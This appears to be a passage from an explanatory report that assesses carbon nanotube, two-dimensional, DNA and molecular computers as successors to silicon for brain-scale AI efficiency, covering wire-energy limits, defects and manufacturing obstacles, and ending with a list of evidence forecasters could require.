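Some researchers keep the ordinary transistor design but replace the silicon with carbon nanotubes or two-dimensional semiconductors. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre across, and it can carry current well at low voltage. A two-dimensional semiconductor is a sheet one molecule thick, so a gate can control it well even when the transistor is very short.

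| Device | Transistors | Clock speed | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotube processor, MIT (2019) | over 14,000 | about 1 MHz at most | – |
| Nanotube tensor chip, Peking University (2024) | 3,000 | – | 0.3 mW |
| Two-dimensional processor, Fudan University (2025) | 5,900 | 1 kHz | 0.43 mW |
| Two-dimensional computer, Penn State (2025) | about 2,000 | up to 25 kHz | – |

The MIT processor ran programs, including one that printed a greeting. Fudan's processor, made with molybdenum disulphide, executed standard 32-bit instructions but worked on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers would take at least 32 clock cycles. It drew 0.43 milliwatts at one kilohertz, or 4.3 × 10^-7 joules per cycle, so the addition would use at least about 1.4 × 10^-5 joules, around 100 million times the energy Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation.

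Those figures are a poor guide to what the materials could do, because the transistors were large and slow, and a slow chip wastes power between operations. The Peking University group calculated that an 8-bit version of its tensor chip, made with a 180-nanometre process, could run at 850 megahertz and reach a trillion operations per joule. That would be quite good for a process from the late 1990s, but it is a projection, and Rubin already achieves 7.6 trillion operations per joule.

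DNA computers use chemical reactions between DNA strands instead of electric currents. In the first experiment, in 1994, Leonard Adleman encoded a small map in DNA and found a route that visited each of its seven points exactly once. The strands tried many routes at the same time, but the laboratory work took seven days. Adleman estimated that one joule could join 2 × 10^19 pairs of strands, which is within a factor of about 20 of the thermodynamic limit. His estimate left out making the DNA, copying it and reading the answer, which used far more energy than the joining.

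Later DNA circuits perform ordinary logic. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree built one from 130 strands that calculated the square root of a four-bit number, rounded down, in about ten hours. DNA could be useful for computing inside a test tube or a living cell, where the inputs are already molecules, but it is a poor candidate for matching the speed of a brain.

### How wires limit a better switch

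If wires take a share w of a chip's energy and a new switch uses s times less energy than the old one, the whole chip improves by:

gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

In a study that Ho and colleagues cite, wires took about half of the chips' switching energy in 2004. At that share, switches that used a thousandth of the energy would make a chip only about twice as efficient. In Ho's model, with the industry's planned wires at 0.6 volts, wires would take 93% of the energy, so even switches that used no energy would save only 7%.

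Molecular components could avoid this problem if they also made the wires shorter. At the same voltage, a wire one-tenth as long uses one-tenth the energy. Drexler's design is efficient partly for this reason, since it fits a whole processor into a space only a few transistors wide. Putting a molecular switch at the end of a conventional wire doesn't reduce the energy the wire uses.

Better switches inside the arithmetic unit would not make it any cheaper to fetch data from DRAM either.

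### Obstacles to a molecular computer

One of Merkle's molecular locks contains about 120,000 atoms. A processor with a million locks would need about 1.2 × 10^11 atoms, and a machine with a single tip, placing one atom a second, would take about 3,800 years to build it. Builders would need either molecules that assemble themselves into a complex pattern or enormous numbers of tips working in parallel. Neither method can yet make anything like a processor.

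**Defects.** An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one fault per million transistors would mean 80,000 faults. Some nanotubes also conduct like metals and can't be switched off. The MIT team found that ordinary circuits would need nanotubes that were 99.999999% semiconducting, but that circuits chosen to tolerate metallic nanotubes would need only 99.99%. In a 160,000-bit molecular memory reported in 2007, only about a quarter of the bits tested worked well, and the switches wore out after roughly ten uses.

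Molecular electronic circuits need contacts that carry electrons from a metal wire into a molecule and out again. Many single molecules have a resistance of megaohms or more. Charging one micrometre of ordinary chip wire through 10 megaohms takes about 2 nanoseconds, several times longer than a clock cycle on an H100. Mechanical molecular computers avoid internal electrical contacts but need converters to exchange data with electronic devices.

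A cubic centimetre packed with Drexler's processors would give off a megawatt of heat. At that density, a 20-watt computer would be a cube 0.27 millimetres across and would produce roughly 50 times as much heat per unit of surface area as an H100. Engineers would have to spread the processors out, and the longer connections would use some of the energy saved.

Merkle's basic memory stores each bit in a four-cell shift register with three locks per cell. A 100-terabyte memory of this kind would fit into about 0.06 cubic centimetres, but building it would require placing about 10^21 atoms correctly. The design also includes a denser memory that uses fewer gates per bit but is slower to read.

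### Could it arrive in time?

Matching the brain on 20 watts will probably require a successor to silicon only if the brain's work takes much more than 10^15 operations a second. If it takes 10^17, silicon's efficiency limit for 8-bit operations is about four times too low. At recent rates of improvement, silicon would reach that limit in the 2040s, so a new technology would have to reach mass production within about 15 to 25 years to keep the trend going.

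The case for expecting progress is strongest for reversible silicon. Existing factories can make it, Ice River has already recovered energy in a working circuit, and a fourfold saving across a whole chip would be enough for the 10^17 estimate. Demand for efficient AI hardware also gives companies a reason to fund the work. Physics doesn't rule out the molecular designs, and living cells contain many working molecular machines.

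Progress in nanotubes was also briefly fast enough. A nanotube computer built in 2013 had 178 transistors, and the MIT processor of 2019 had over 14,000, so the count doubled about once a year. At that pace, nanotube chips would reach the H100's 80 billion transistors around 2040. But none of the later chips in the table has as many transistors as MIT's.

In the more than 50 years since Aviram and Ratner's proposal, molecular electronics has produced no general-purpose processor, and Drexler's rod logic has not gone beyond calculations in over 30 years. New chips must also beat the silicon available when they arrive, which will have had another decade or two of improvement. Reversible silicon saves energy by running slowly, a tradeoff that better manufacturing won't remove. This is a problem because most buyers of AI chips currently pay far more for speed than for electricity.

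Reversible silicon could plausibly add a small factor in time, probably first in devices with a tight power limit. Molecular computers should have no place in a central projection for the 2040s. A forecaster should include either technology only as a separate scenario with its own probability, and ask for the following evidence before giving it much weight:

- **A complete computation.** The measured energy should include the clock, the power supply, memory and any conversion to ordinary electronic signals. For chemical computers, it should include preparing the inputs and reading the answer.
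- **A current competitor.** The comparison should be with the best conventional chip doing the same work at the same precision, with its voltage lowered if the new device is also allowed to run slowly.
- **Useful speed.** Operations per second for each square millimetre and each dollar show how much hardware the saving requires.
- **Growth in scale.** Several successive devices should have more parts and fewer defects than the last. A single record-breaking transistor doesn't establish a trend.
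- **Independent measurements.** A second laboratory should reproduce the saving, especially if the first result comes from a company that is raising money.
- **A manufacturing route.** The developers should have a pilot production line and a known yield, since it took silicon transistors many years to get from there to billions on a chip.
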